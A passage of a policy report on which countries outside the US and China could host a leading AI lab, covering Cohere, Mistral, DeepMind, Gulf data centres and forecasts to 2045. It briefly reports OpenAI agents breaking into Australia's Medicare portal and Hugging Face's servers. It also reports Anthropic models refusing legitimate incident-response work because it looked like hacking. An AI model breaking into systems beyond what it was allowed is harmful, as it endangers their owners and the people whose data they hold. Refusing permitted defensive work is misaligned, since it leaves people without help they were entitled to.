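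Cohere is the exception. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the Transformer as a 20-year-old intern at Google, founded it in Toronto in 2019 with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst. It sells its Command models to companies and governments that want to run AI on their own computers, and has no large consumer product. 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million, less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's.

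### Cohere's new money and its second home

On 29 October 2026 Cohere (2026) announced the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion, or about US$5 billion. The round values the company at C$35.7 billion (Dina 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). The investors include Nvidia, the German retail group Schwarz, Bell's venture fund and Prosperity7, which belongs to the Saudi oil company Aramco (Telecompaper, *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*).

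The federal government is investing C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which has promised in return to stay Canadian, according to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026). The stake is less than 5 per cent of the company, so Ottawa's votes give it less influence than the promise does. Ottawa could also use its foreign-investment law to block a takeover, but neither the promise nor the law would stop the best researchers from leaving one by one.

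Cohere is also becoming partly German. In September it agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, which had Germany's first leading lab but has since moved from training frontier models to fitting AI into other companies' software. The new company will keep Cohere's name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) says the deal should close by year-end if regulators approve, and cites a source who calls it a purchase by Cohere.

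Cohere's two headquarters make it unclear which country to credit under the usual rule. Most forecasters would probably still call it Canadian, since the larger partner, the chief executive and the name come from Toronto. But Schwarz has pledged €500 million, will also supply computing power, and is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips. If Cohere trains its largest model there, Germany would get the credit under a rule based on where the chips are.

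Gomez talks of a champion "at the frontier", but Cohere's models aren't there now. The company has no score in Epoch AI's September data. In August none of its models scored above those of the Korean start-ups Motif and Upstage on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Cohere may have been aiming for models that are cheap to run on a customer's own chips, and an index of ability doesn't measure that. Even so, the gap suggests Cohere needs better training methods as well as more chips.

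If Cohere raises the full amount, it can afford to pass the hundredfold test for two or three years, or the tenfold test for about one, before it needs much more revenue or another funding round. At the fastest growth in costs considered earlier, a lab barely passing the hundredfold test would spend at most $2.7 billion on research computing over 2027 and 2028. Passing the tenfold test would cost $2.4 billion to $6 billion in 2027 alone.

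### Canada's computing and hydroelectric power

The Canadian government set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024, for public supercomputers, private data centres and subsidies for smaller companies that rent chips. It promised C$240 million of this to Cohere, which used the American company CoreWeave to build and run the data centre. In its 2025 budget, the government promised C$926 million over five years for public AI computing, though most of that came out of the earlier sum. South Korea plans to spend more than twice the C$2 billion on its frontier project in 2027 alone.

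Canada generates about 60 per cent of its electricity from hydropower, and a lab with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would use only about 3 per cent of the national supply. But the provinces control that electricity, and those with the most hydropower have started to ration it. Since 2023, Quebec has required the energy minister's approval for any new connection above five megawatts. British Columbia is offering AI projects 300 megawatts every two years, which is plenty for a training cluster but far too little for a lab the size of OpenAI. Alberta has gas and more favourable rules, and developers there are planning much larger sites, mostly in the hope of attracting American tenants.

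### What Australia trains and what it hosts

Australia has no counterpart to Cohere or AI21. Maincode, a Melbourne start-up, has built a small language model called Matilda from scratch. Sovereign Australia AI, another start-up, ordered 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 2025 to train models on Australian data. Canva, based in Sydney, trains models that produce layouts and images. It is the only one of the three with enough revenue to pay for a large training run, but its business is design software rather than general-purpose models.

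The hundredfold test is easy to pass on published figures, since 256 B200s running continuously could do it in nine or ten months, though on the likely true figures they would need about eight years. Australia could therefore technically pass if a start-up or university there chose to try, but the attempt would have to come soon, because the cut-off will rise when someone publishes a figure for a larger run.

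Far more money is going into data centres. Amazon plans to spend A$20 billion on them in Australia between 2025 and 2029. In December 2025 OpenAI and NextDC, an Australian data-centre company, announced plans for a A$7 billion campus in western Sydney. Firmus, which is building in Tasmania with Nvidia's support, hopes to have 1.6 gigawatts of capacity across several sites by 2028.

Australia has plenty of empty land and some of the world's best sunshine and wind. However, ageing coal plants still supply nearly half its electricity, and it bans nuclear power. A lab with OpenAI's capacity would use about 6 per cent of the national electricity supply. Solar power is very cheap at midday, but chips cost too much to leave idle at night, so a large site also needs batteries, gas or a strong grid connection. These limits don't rule out an Australian lab, but it would have to compete for land and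 power with Amazon and OpenAI, which can pay more.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 is mainly about attracting data centres, spreading the use of AI and dealing with its harms. It mostly gathers existing programmes, worth about A$460 million, and doesn't fund a frontier model. In October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training. A company that trains a model in Australia on Australian books and newspapers may therefore have to pay for them, while competitors abroad face looser rules. Writers had good reason to oppose an exception, but the lack of one gives local labs another reason to train abroad.

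In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance system, and the government didn't hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government is preparing tougher rules for AI companies, and a national lab doesn't seem to be part of its response. That is reasonable, because an Australian model wouldn't have kept an American agent out of the portal.

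The Australian government therefore aims to host foreign labs and regulate them. It could afford to do more, since Australia's economy is about as large as South Korea's and a project like the Korean one would cost roughly 0.2 per cent of a year's output. But Australia lacks a team to fund, and would have to recruit most of one from abroad.

### The likeliest route for each country

| | A start-up that grows at home | A foreign lab that moves | A share in a joint lab |
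|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | AI21 has stopped trying, and founders often sell early | Likeliest, through SSI, but its money and chips are American | Not a member of Leicht's proposed lab |
| Canada | Likeliest, through Cohere | Foreign labs open research offices but keep their headquarters at home | A first member of Leicht's proposed lab |
| Australia | Could pass the hundredfold test on public figures, but no team is near the front | Foreign labs rent data centres instead | Likeliest for the harder tests, but the headquarters would probably be elsewhere |

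Canada is the closest of the three to hosting a leading lab. Its company Cohere trains its own models and has new funding, and the government has bought a share in it. To pass the capability test, Cohere would first have to catch up with Korean start-ups that have raised far less money. A good score for its next large model would be the first sign that it can.

Relative to its size, Israel probably has more people who could run a leading lab than Canada does, but they work for Nvidia, SSI or start-ups that do something else. A new company could form quickly if a few dozen of them left together, as happened with Mistral in Paris, but it would have to turn down American takeover offers to remain Israeli.

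Australia's best chance of a share in a strong model is to join other countries in a shared lab. To host the lab's headquarters too, the government would have to offer its partners something they couldn't easily get at home, most likely a very large site with its own power supply.

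## France, Germany, Britain and the Gulf states

France, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have each passed the tenfold compute test at some point, which Canada and Australia have never clearly done. Saudi Arabia passed with Metabrain, a 2024 model from the oil company Aramco that used about a fifth as much training compute as the largest known run at the time. Britain hosts one of the world's best labs, but an American company owns it. Germany has money and chips, and is about to share with Canada the only lab it has that was once a leading one.

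### Mistral's money and owners

Mistral raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) in September 2026 in a round led by the Korean company Samsung. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that the deal nearly doubled Mistral's valuation, to more than €21 billion. Investors value Cohere at about the same amount. The €3 billion Mistral raised is almost exactly what South Korea's government plans to spend on its own frontier project in 2027.

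The other two lead investors were PSG Equity, an American firm that already held shares, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists Nvidia, the American investors a16z and BlackRock, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors. ASML held about 11 per cent after leading the previous round. Mistral has owners from so many countries that the ownership rule does not clearly determine its nationality. But no foreign company controls it, and its headquarters are in Paris, so few people would dispute that it is French.

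Mistral's revenue is still small. BCG put it at 2 per cent of OpenAI's in early 2026, which fits the figure of about $400 million a year that Mistral reported in February. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expected more than €1 billion for 2026 as a whole, but Anthropic was earning €1 billion roughly every week by July.

Mistral has put much of its money into its own data centres. It trained Large 3, its previous flagship, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Franzen. The Large 4 cluster, ten months later, had about three times as much computing power. Mistral is so adding capacity almost as fast as the leaders, but from a very small base. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a site south of Paris with 13,800 newer chips, and it has a €1.2 billion project in Sweden due to open in 2027.

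France passed the tenfold test until July 2026 because of Mistral Large 2. Based on public figures, Mistral could pass it again by running the cluster that trained Large 4 for just under six months, or all 13,800 of the newer chips for seven weeks. But if the largest training run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the 13,800 chips would need about sixteen months, and the cut-off would rise several-fold in that time.

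### How close Large 4 comes

Mistral Large 4 is much better than Medium 3.5, the model that left the company fifteen months behind in April. Artificial Analysis scores them 26 and 5 on the current version of its Intelligence Index. In early October, the preview of Large 4 scored 38 on an older version. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that this was the best result from outside the United States and China. France had therefore overtaken the Korean start-ups that led in August. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, also ranks France third, but finds the publicity more spectacular than the technology.

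Large 4 may even have passed the capability test. It scored 38 points on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index, from about the same time, and DeepSeek's August model scored 36. The DeepSeek model has an ECI of 155.2, so if the two indexes rank these models alike, Large 4's ECI is also near 155.

When Large 4 came out, it needed an ECI of about 150 to be within a year of the frontier. That threshold rose to 154 on 18 November, a year after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A score of 152 would have given France a leading lab for the six weeks before the threshold rose, and 155 would still give it one.

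Mistral Large 4 compares less well with the leading closed models on harder tests. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60 per cent of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, stayed at 58. Large 4's gap to Opus 5.5 grew from 20 points to 33. The ECI includes many public benchmarks, so France could pass the capability test with a model that is more than a year behind on unfamiliar work.

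Mistral's Large 4 seems to have had too little reinforcement learning in particular. Three more weeks of it raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 per cent, according to Nolan. That is Mistral's own figure, and it is below the 60.9 per cent that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored. Still, such a large gain suggests Mistral can close part of the gap without a much larger pre-training run.

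Mistral also has a plausible market. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, so they switched to an open-weight model from China's Z.ai. Mistral wants to sell to customers who need a model for this kind of work but don't trust Chinese ones. Its Large 4 scored higher than any other model on one security test, though Maier points out that several closed models scored near zero because they refused the task.

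### Nuclear power and a second French lab

France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors and usually produces more than it uses. Its net exports in 2024 were about 89 terawatt-hours, five times what a lab with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would use in a year. Reactors also run at night, so a French data centre needs fewer batteries than an Australian one. The government has set aside 35 sites for data centres and promised faster grid connections. That promise probably matters more than the reactors, since delay costs a data centre more than expensive power does.

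The biggest French project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Mistral, Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX are backing it and hope to open it in 2028. Mistral's involvement makes the campus more useful to a French lab than most foreign-funded sites, but Mistral would have to pay for the chips it used.

Paris also has AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build models that learn how the physical world works, partly from video. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end. If he is right, France could have a leading lab that does badly on today's benchmarks, most of which test language models.

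### Germany's chips and missing labs

Germany has good AI companies, but none of them is trying to build the best general-purpose model. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg makes image generators, DeepL in Cologne makes translation software, and Helsing in Munich builds military systems. Aleph Alpha tried, but then turned to consulting and agreed to combine with Cohere. The government spent €14 million on a consortium that released Teuken-7B, a small model for European languages, in November 2024. Its training took about 0.3 per cent as much compute as the largest training run at the time, according to the usual formula for estimating compute.

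Germany does not lack hardware. JUPITER, a public supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. A team with the whole machine to itself could reach today's public cut-off for the tenfold test in ten weeks, but hundreds of scientific projects share it. Deutsche Telekom opened a data centre in Munich in early 2026, mainly for manufacturers, with room for 10,000 newer chips, and Schwarz is building a much larger one.

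Cohere is the most likely user of the Schwarz site. It could give Germany a partial claim to a leading lab, though not one that Germans built.

### What the European Union has paid for

The European Union has announced far more money than it has committed.

| Programme | Date | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | February 2025 | €37 million | Open models in the EU's languages |
| InvestAI | February 2025 | €200 billion hoped for, including €20 billion for gigafactories | Mostly private investment in AI |
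| Gigafactory call | July 2026 | €30 billion sought, about €1 billion committed | Seven very large data centres |
| Stake in Mistral | September 2026 | Part of the €3 billion round | A share in an existing lab |
| EFAI | December 2026 | Over €1 billion at the start | A non-profit research lab |

OpenEuroLLM spreads its budget thinly across twenty universities, companies and computing centres. The whole budget would pay for perhaps a thirteenth of Grok 4's training run.

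The gigafactories, which the Commission wants to equip with about 100,000 advanced chips each, could make more difference. With chips like the ones Mistral uses, one could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine weeks. But if the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, a site that opened at the end of 2028 would need five and a half months just to reach the hundredfold cut-off. The sites are also meant to serve start-ups, universities and industry, so a lab would have to persuade the other users to wait. If the EU wants a leading lab, the stake in Mistral is a better example to follow, because the money goes to a team that already trains large models.

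### Does regulation hold Europe back?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral's Large 4 is estimated to have used nearly twice that, so the company has to assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. Lawyers and safety testers cost a company with a few hundred million in revenue proportionately more than they cost OpenAI. Legal uncertainty may do more harm than these duties. Meta kept some models out of the EU in 2024 because it couldn't tell how regulators would apply privacy law.

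The timing of the EU's AI Act doesn't fit Mistral's growing lag, which had already roughly doubled by May 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began that August. The rules also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so they give foreign labs no advantage there. Britain has no equivalent law, yet no British-owned lab is near the front either. EU copyright law is fairly permissive, since it lets companies train on published works unless the owners opt out.

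Other rules may matter more to Europe's AI companies than the AI Act. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported in 2024 that about 30 per cent of the billion-dollar start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He blamed small capital markets and 27 sets of national rules. The economists Olivier Coste and Yann Coatanlem blame employment law. They argue that a large company that can't dismiss people cheaply will avoid projects that are likely to fail. Both explanations fit the evidence better than the AI Act does, but the problems they describe would be much harder for the EU to fix than the Act, whose rules on high-risk uses the Commission proposed delaying in November 2025.

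### Google DeepMind's two homes

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, after Facebook had also shown interest. DeepMind needed far more computing power than British investors would pay for, and Google agreed to leave it in London. For years it ran almost as a separate institute and sought more legal independence from Google, but talks ended in 2021 without a deal.

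In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, to compete with OpenAI. The combined lab has its headquarters in London, and large teams in London and California work on Gemini. Most of its chips are in the United States, and Google's American businesses deliver its products to users.

DeepMind is hard to classify by country. Epoch AI lists two of its older language models, Gopher from 2021 and Chinchilla from 2022, as purely British, although Google had owned DeepMind for years. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the world's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Britain could claim a large share of that model based on where the work was done, but no British-owned model had a score close to it.

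For the British government, ownership probably matters more. Britain gets the jobs, taxes and a steady supply of people who know how to build frontier models. But Google decides what to train and whom to sell it to, and the US government can give Google orders. The June order on Fable and Mythos covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar order to Google could stop researchers in London from using a model they had helped build.

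Forecasters have argued since 2023 about which of these countries will matter most to AI. On the play-money market *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important* to AI, Britain has a 32 per cent chance, France 28 and the United Arab Emirates 6. One trader favoured Britain because it has DeepMind. Another replied that Google owns the lab and that the United States would stop Britain from nationalising it.

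### Britain's attempts at a lab of its own

The British government has set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in domestic companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, pledged £400 million for British-controlled computing in June 2026. The two commitments total up to about $1.2 billion, a third of Mistral's latest round.

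Cosine, a London start-up about three years old, announced its Lumen Sovereign project the same week and calls it Britain's first sovereign frontier model. BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and others have signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it, though such memoranda rarely commit anyone to pay. Cosine became known for a coding agent that it made by further training OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it is not known to have done a large training run of its own.

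Cosine plans to train Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. If it had the whole machine, Cosine could reach the public hundredfold cut-off in a month and the tenfold cut-off in ten months. A model trained this way could be useful to a bank that can't send its data abroad, but Cosine would also need the data and post-training skill that even Mistral has struggled to build.

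Former DeepMind staff are more likely to build a leading British lab. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised about $1 billion in 2026. He wants to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human writing. Like LeCun's plan, this relies on a new method that may not work. If it does work, an American company might want to buy Ineffable, though this time the government could block the sale.

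### What the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building

Abu Dhabi has three organisations that could produce a leading model. G42 is a technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The Technology Innovation Institute made Falcon 180B, the model that once passed both compute tests. MBZUAI, a graduate university devoted to AI, opened in 2020 and has recruited professors from around the world.

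The institute has since turned to smaller models. The largest of its Falcon-H1 series, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Later that year, MBZUAI trained K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 12 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, both runs come within about 5 per cent of the hundredfold cut-off at the time. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, so the public figures don't settle whether the Emirates pass that test. MBZUAI also made a reasoning model, K2 Think, by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

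Much larger sums are going into data centres for foreign labs. G42 is building a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI will use the first gigawatt, which Oracle will help to run. Under a deal with the United States announced in May 2025, the Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the Emirates. In return, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres.

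Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, the national AI company, in May 2025. Humain wants about six gigawatts of data centres by 2034, including a 500-megawatt one for xAI, now SpaceXAI. It has its own Arabic model, ALLaM, but has also turned to MiniMax and Mistral for help. In early 2026 it invested $3 billion in xAI, almost as much as Mistral raised in September.

Both countries are therefore mostly renting out capacity and buying shares in foreign labs. MGX, for example, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These investments make sense for oil states that want income after oil, and they give the Gulf some influence over who gets computing power. They don't create a Gulf lab, and a competing local model would annoy the companies that rent the capacity.

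Gulf labs may already have access to enough chips for a real attempt. In November 2025 the United States let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that they met security and reporting rules. With all 35,000, G42 could reach the public tenfold cut-off in under three weeks and today's likely true cut-off in about six months. No lab in Europe could do the latter with its own chips. But Washington has since restored older licence requirements for the Gulf, so a lab that depended on such chips would need American approval each time it expanded.

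### The Iran war

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 made the Gulf look less safe for expensive equipment. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. A data centre that takes two years to build can be destroyed by a missile in minutes, and air defences for a site of several square miles are expensive.

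In April, Epoch AI expected a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz to slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably not to derail the global build-out. Such a crisis could hurt or help a Gulf lab. Lower oil exports leave less money for risky projects, and foreign researchers have a reason to leave. But if American tenants stayed away, G42 would have spare power and buildings, which a local lab might get cheaply.

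### Switzerland and Singapore

Among Europe's other states, Switzerland has the best claim, since its two technical universities trained Apertus. Their supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 of the same kind of chip as Isambard-AI and could reach the public tenfold cut-off in about five months. Zurich also has many experienced researchers, but a good number work for Google and other American companies, and no Swiss company is trying to build a frontier model. Singapore has money, good universities and a government that carries out its plans. But it has little land or electricity, its SEA-LION models build on other developers' weights, and its companies now need American licences for the best chips.

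### Which state is closest

The ranking below is based on how likely each state is to have a leading lab of its own in the next few years. Google DeepMind counts as American.

| State | Tenfold compute test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1st: Mistral trains large models regularly and owns enough chips for the public cut-off | 1st: Large 4 may already have passed |
| United Arab Emirates | 2nd: the most chips, but mostly for tenants | 3rd: MBZUAI trains good models, but well below the front in size |
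| Germany | 3rd: large clusters, and Cohere as a possible user | 4th: depends on Cohere's next model |
| Britain | 4th: Isambard-AI is small and other researchers need it | 2nd: more people with frontier experience than anywhere else in Europe |
| Saudi Arabia | 5th: Humain has the money and a chip licence, but prefers to host | 5th: relies on foreign developers for its better models |

France's lead is clearer on capability than on compute. The Emirates would move ahead on the tenfold test if Abu Dhabi gave MBZUAI all of G42's licensed chips for half a year, but no government can produce a good model simply by deciding to. Britain could move up quickly if Silver's method works or if a large group left Google DeepMind together.

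## Estimating the chances to 2045

France is the closest of these countries to having a leading lab of its own, but the order could change several times in nineteen years. Nobody has a reliable model of that period. The best evidence is how well forecasters have done on similar questions and how other expensive technologies spread.

### Two forecasts that came true

Metaculus forecasters have been right twice about frontier labs outside the United States. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved yes on 28 May 2024, after 136 forecasters had put the chance at 83 per cent. PeterWildeford's question about countries that aren't democracies had resolved yes in September 2023, with 43 forecasters putting the chance at 85 per cent.

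A Chinese frontier lab would have made the answer to both questions yes, since China isn't a democracy. The two-point difference therefore implied very little chance that China would fail and another non-democracy would succeed, though different people answered the two questions. The Emirates got there first, with Falcon 180B. The forecasters were right that a non-democracy would succeed, but they probably expected it to be China.

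Neither question page gives a reason for the outcome. Falcon's release date explains the result for non-democracies. For China, the most likely candidate is GLM-4, which Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) released in January 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4 used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute of the largest run at the time. The cut-off was probably near a tenth of GPT-4's compute, because Yandex needed about ten times the compute of its YaLM model to qualify, and that would be 9 per cent of GPT-4's total.

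The hundredfold test would have left nothing to forecast about China, because Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, from August 2022, had already passed it, using about 12 per cent as much compute as the largest training run of its day. Even the stricter cut-off included Falcon, which was much less capable than GPT-4. Anyone who took the 85 per cent as the chance that an autocracy would host a serious rival to OpenAI would have been badly misled.

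Another Metaculus forecast already looks wrong. In September 2025, 24 forecasters expected that in January 2030 the largest model from a non-authoritarian country would have used 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP more training compute than the largest from an authoritarian one. Grok 4 had already used about 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP more than Qwen3-Max, roughly 17 times the predicted gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) also underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks. Given these errors, a forecast for 2045 needs wide ranges.

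### Forecasts that are still open

No public forecast seems to exist for any of the 2045 country questions. The 2023 list contains questions but no probabilities, and *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research* says that Metaculus developed only a subset of them. Forecasters have worked on related questions, mostly in small numbers.

In October 2025, 184 traders in the prediction market *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important* put Britain narrowly ahead of France, and gave Israel a 9 per cent chance, Japan 6, India 3 and South Korea 1.8. France had led by one percentage point in May. The market's exclusion of chip supply counts against South Korea, but 1.8 per cent still looks too low after the Korean start-ups' results in 2026. A country can be important to AI without a leading lab, so these odds are only a rough guide to which countries will host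 one.

Forecasters may be too optimistic about large training runs outside the United States. In December 2025 the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 81 per cent for an American run of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 and 55 per cent for a non-American one. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* stood at 73 per cent in May 2026, with 13 traders, some of them bots. That market closes at the end of December, and the largest Chinese run with a public estimate is about a seventh of the required size. The run must also take place in China, so one in Malaysia wouldn't count.

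Forecasts about new labs depend on what counts as new. In April 2025, 48 traders on Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* gave a 90 per cent chance that one would reach at least second place. That question counts any lab missing from a list of mostly American companies as new, so DeepSeek or Moonshot would qualify. Metaculus counts only labs that become leading within two years of their founding. By June 2026, its 41 forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance of at most one such lab before 2030 and a 33 per cent chance of two or three, according to the page for Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*. They had been slightly more hopeful about new labs in 2025.

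The broadest survey comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 46 per cent of respondents leaned towards the view that two or three actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54 per cent leaned towards dozens. Only a tenth chose a point near the middle of the scale. Their *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* attributes the split to disagreement over whether better AI will keep requiring more computing power.

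Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over, the largest group. Most respondents were foreign-policy specialists in North America. The survey is therefore better evidence that informed people disagree than that dozens of labs will emerge.

Recent releases point towards concentration in fewer countries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies an index that competition regulators use, the sum of the squares of each country's percentage share of frontier models. The index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same score. That number fell from 3.4 to 1.8. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, but American and Chinese organisations made 147 of the 164 models in the larger 2025 sample.

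### How other technologies spread

| Technology | Countries that reached it | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Ten between 1945 and 2006 | Nine still have them; South Africa dismantled its own |
| Orbital launch on a home-built rocket | Eleven between 1957 and 2022 | Only Russia, the United States and China have put people in orbit |
| Leading-edge logic chips | The United States, Japan and several European countries, then South Korea and Taiwan | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
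| Engines for the largest airliners | The United States and Britain | The same two; France makes engines for smaller airliners with an American partner |

Building a nuclear weapon or a satellite launcher is a fixed goal, so a country can still succeed decades late. After the first two countries, eight more built nuclear weapons over 57 years and nine more reached orbit over 64 years. If about twenty countries besides the first two had the industry to try, the average one had about a 0.7 per cent chance each year in both cases, or 12 to 13 per cent over nineteen years.

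Chipmaking is a better comparison for AI because the leaders keep advancing and each generation costs more. Around 2000, some two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips, and now three can. South Korea and Taiwan are the only newcomers from the last forty years that have stayed among the leaders. Two successes among the same twenty candidates over forty years give each candidate a yearly chance of 0.25 per cent, or about 5 per cent over nineteen years. Even rich newcomers dropped out. Abu Dhabi put billions of dollars into the chipmaker GlobalFoundries from 2009, but the company stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018 because too few customers would have paid for them.

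The ability to make jet engines has spread even more slowly, since much of the knowledge comes from decades of building and repairing them. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 while developing the engine that later made it a leader, and survived because the British government nationalised it. AI researchers publish more and change employers more often than jet-engine engineers, so AI expertise will probably spread faster.

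The short history of AI gives much higher odds. Five countries outside the United States and China made runs that passed the tenfold test between August 2021 and July 2024: Israel, South Korea, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and France. Counting up to December 2026, and again assuming twenty candidates, each country's chance is nearly 5 per cent a year, or about 60 per cent over nineteen years. But no country other than the United States and China is known to have made such a run in the 29 months since July 2024. A sensible average chance of passing the tenfold test over the nineteen years lies between the 5 per cent estimated from chips and the 60 per cent estimated from early AI, probably nearer the lower figure.

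### What "in any year" does to the odds

The 2023 questions need only one successful year, which turns a small yearly chance into a large total:

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

| Yearly chance | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 3% | 11% | 24% | 44% |
| 5% | 19% | 37% | 62% |

The formula assumes that each year is independent of the others, but whatever kept a country out last year will probably keep it out this year too. Suppose there is an even chance that the United States will let a country buy all the chips it needs, giving it a 6 per cent chance each year, and an even chance that it never will, giving the country no chance. The average is 3 per cent a year, but the total chance by 2045 is 35 per cent, not the 44 per cent the formula gives. If the country instead had a one-in-ten chance of getting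 30 per cent a year and otherwise had no chance, the average would again be 3 per cent, but the total would be only 10 per cent.

Countries' chances are also linked. If ten countries each had an independent 10 per cent chance, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. If they all depended on the same event, such as a collapse in the cost of training, that chance would be only 10 per cent. One country's success can also lower another's chances, because a shared European lab can have its headquarters in only one country and an experienced team can move to only one.

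### If the largest runs stop growing

Growth in training compute may already be slowing as power, capital and data become tighter limits than chips, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the largest runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. Over four years, that is about 3.3-fold a year, below the recent rate of fivefold a year. Costs have also risen more slowly than some insiders expected. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that frontier models would cost around $1 billion to train in 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Epoch AI's database had no run that expensive as of July 2026.

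A complete stop in the growth of the largest run would change the compute tests most. If that run stayed at its 2030 size while chips kept improving by 49 per cent a year, the price of a run a tenth as large would fall tenfold about every six years. If costs grew at the middle rate until 2030, such a run would cost $3.9 billion that year, about $390 million in 2036 and under $40 million in 2042. Most rich countries could pass the tests by then if they chose to.

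The capability test would get easier too, but less reliably, because the leaders could still improve their data and methods, leaving a cheap copy of an old model behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* similarly objects to relying on falling costs because a state's enemies may have newer systems.

### If AI takes over the research

In June 2026, some 1,900 Metaculus forecasters put the first general AI system in February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041, all before 2045. If the leaders used such a system to extend their lead and kept it to themselves, a latecomer would have about six years to catch up instead of nineteen. A 3 per cent yearly chance adds up to only 17 per cent over six years.

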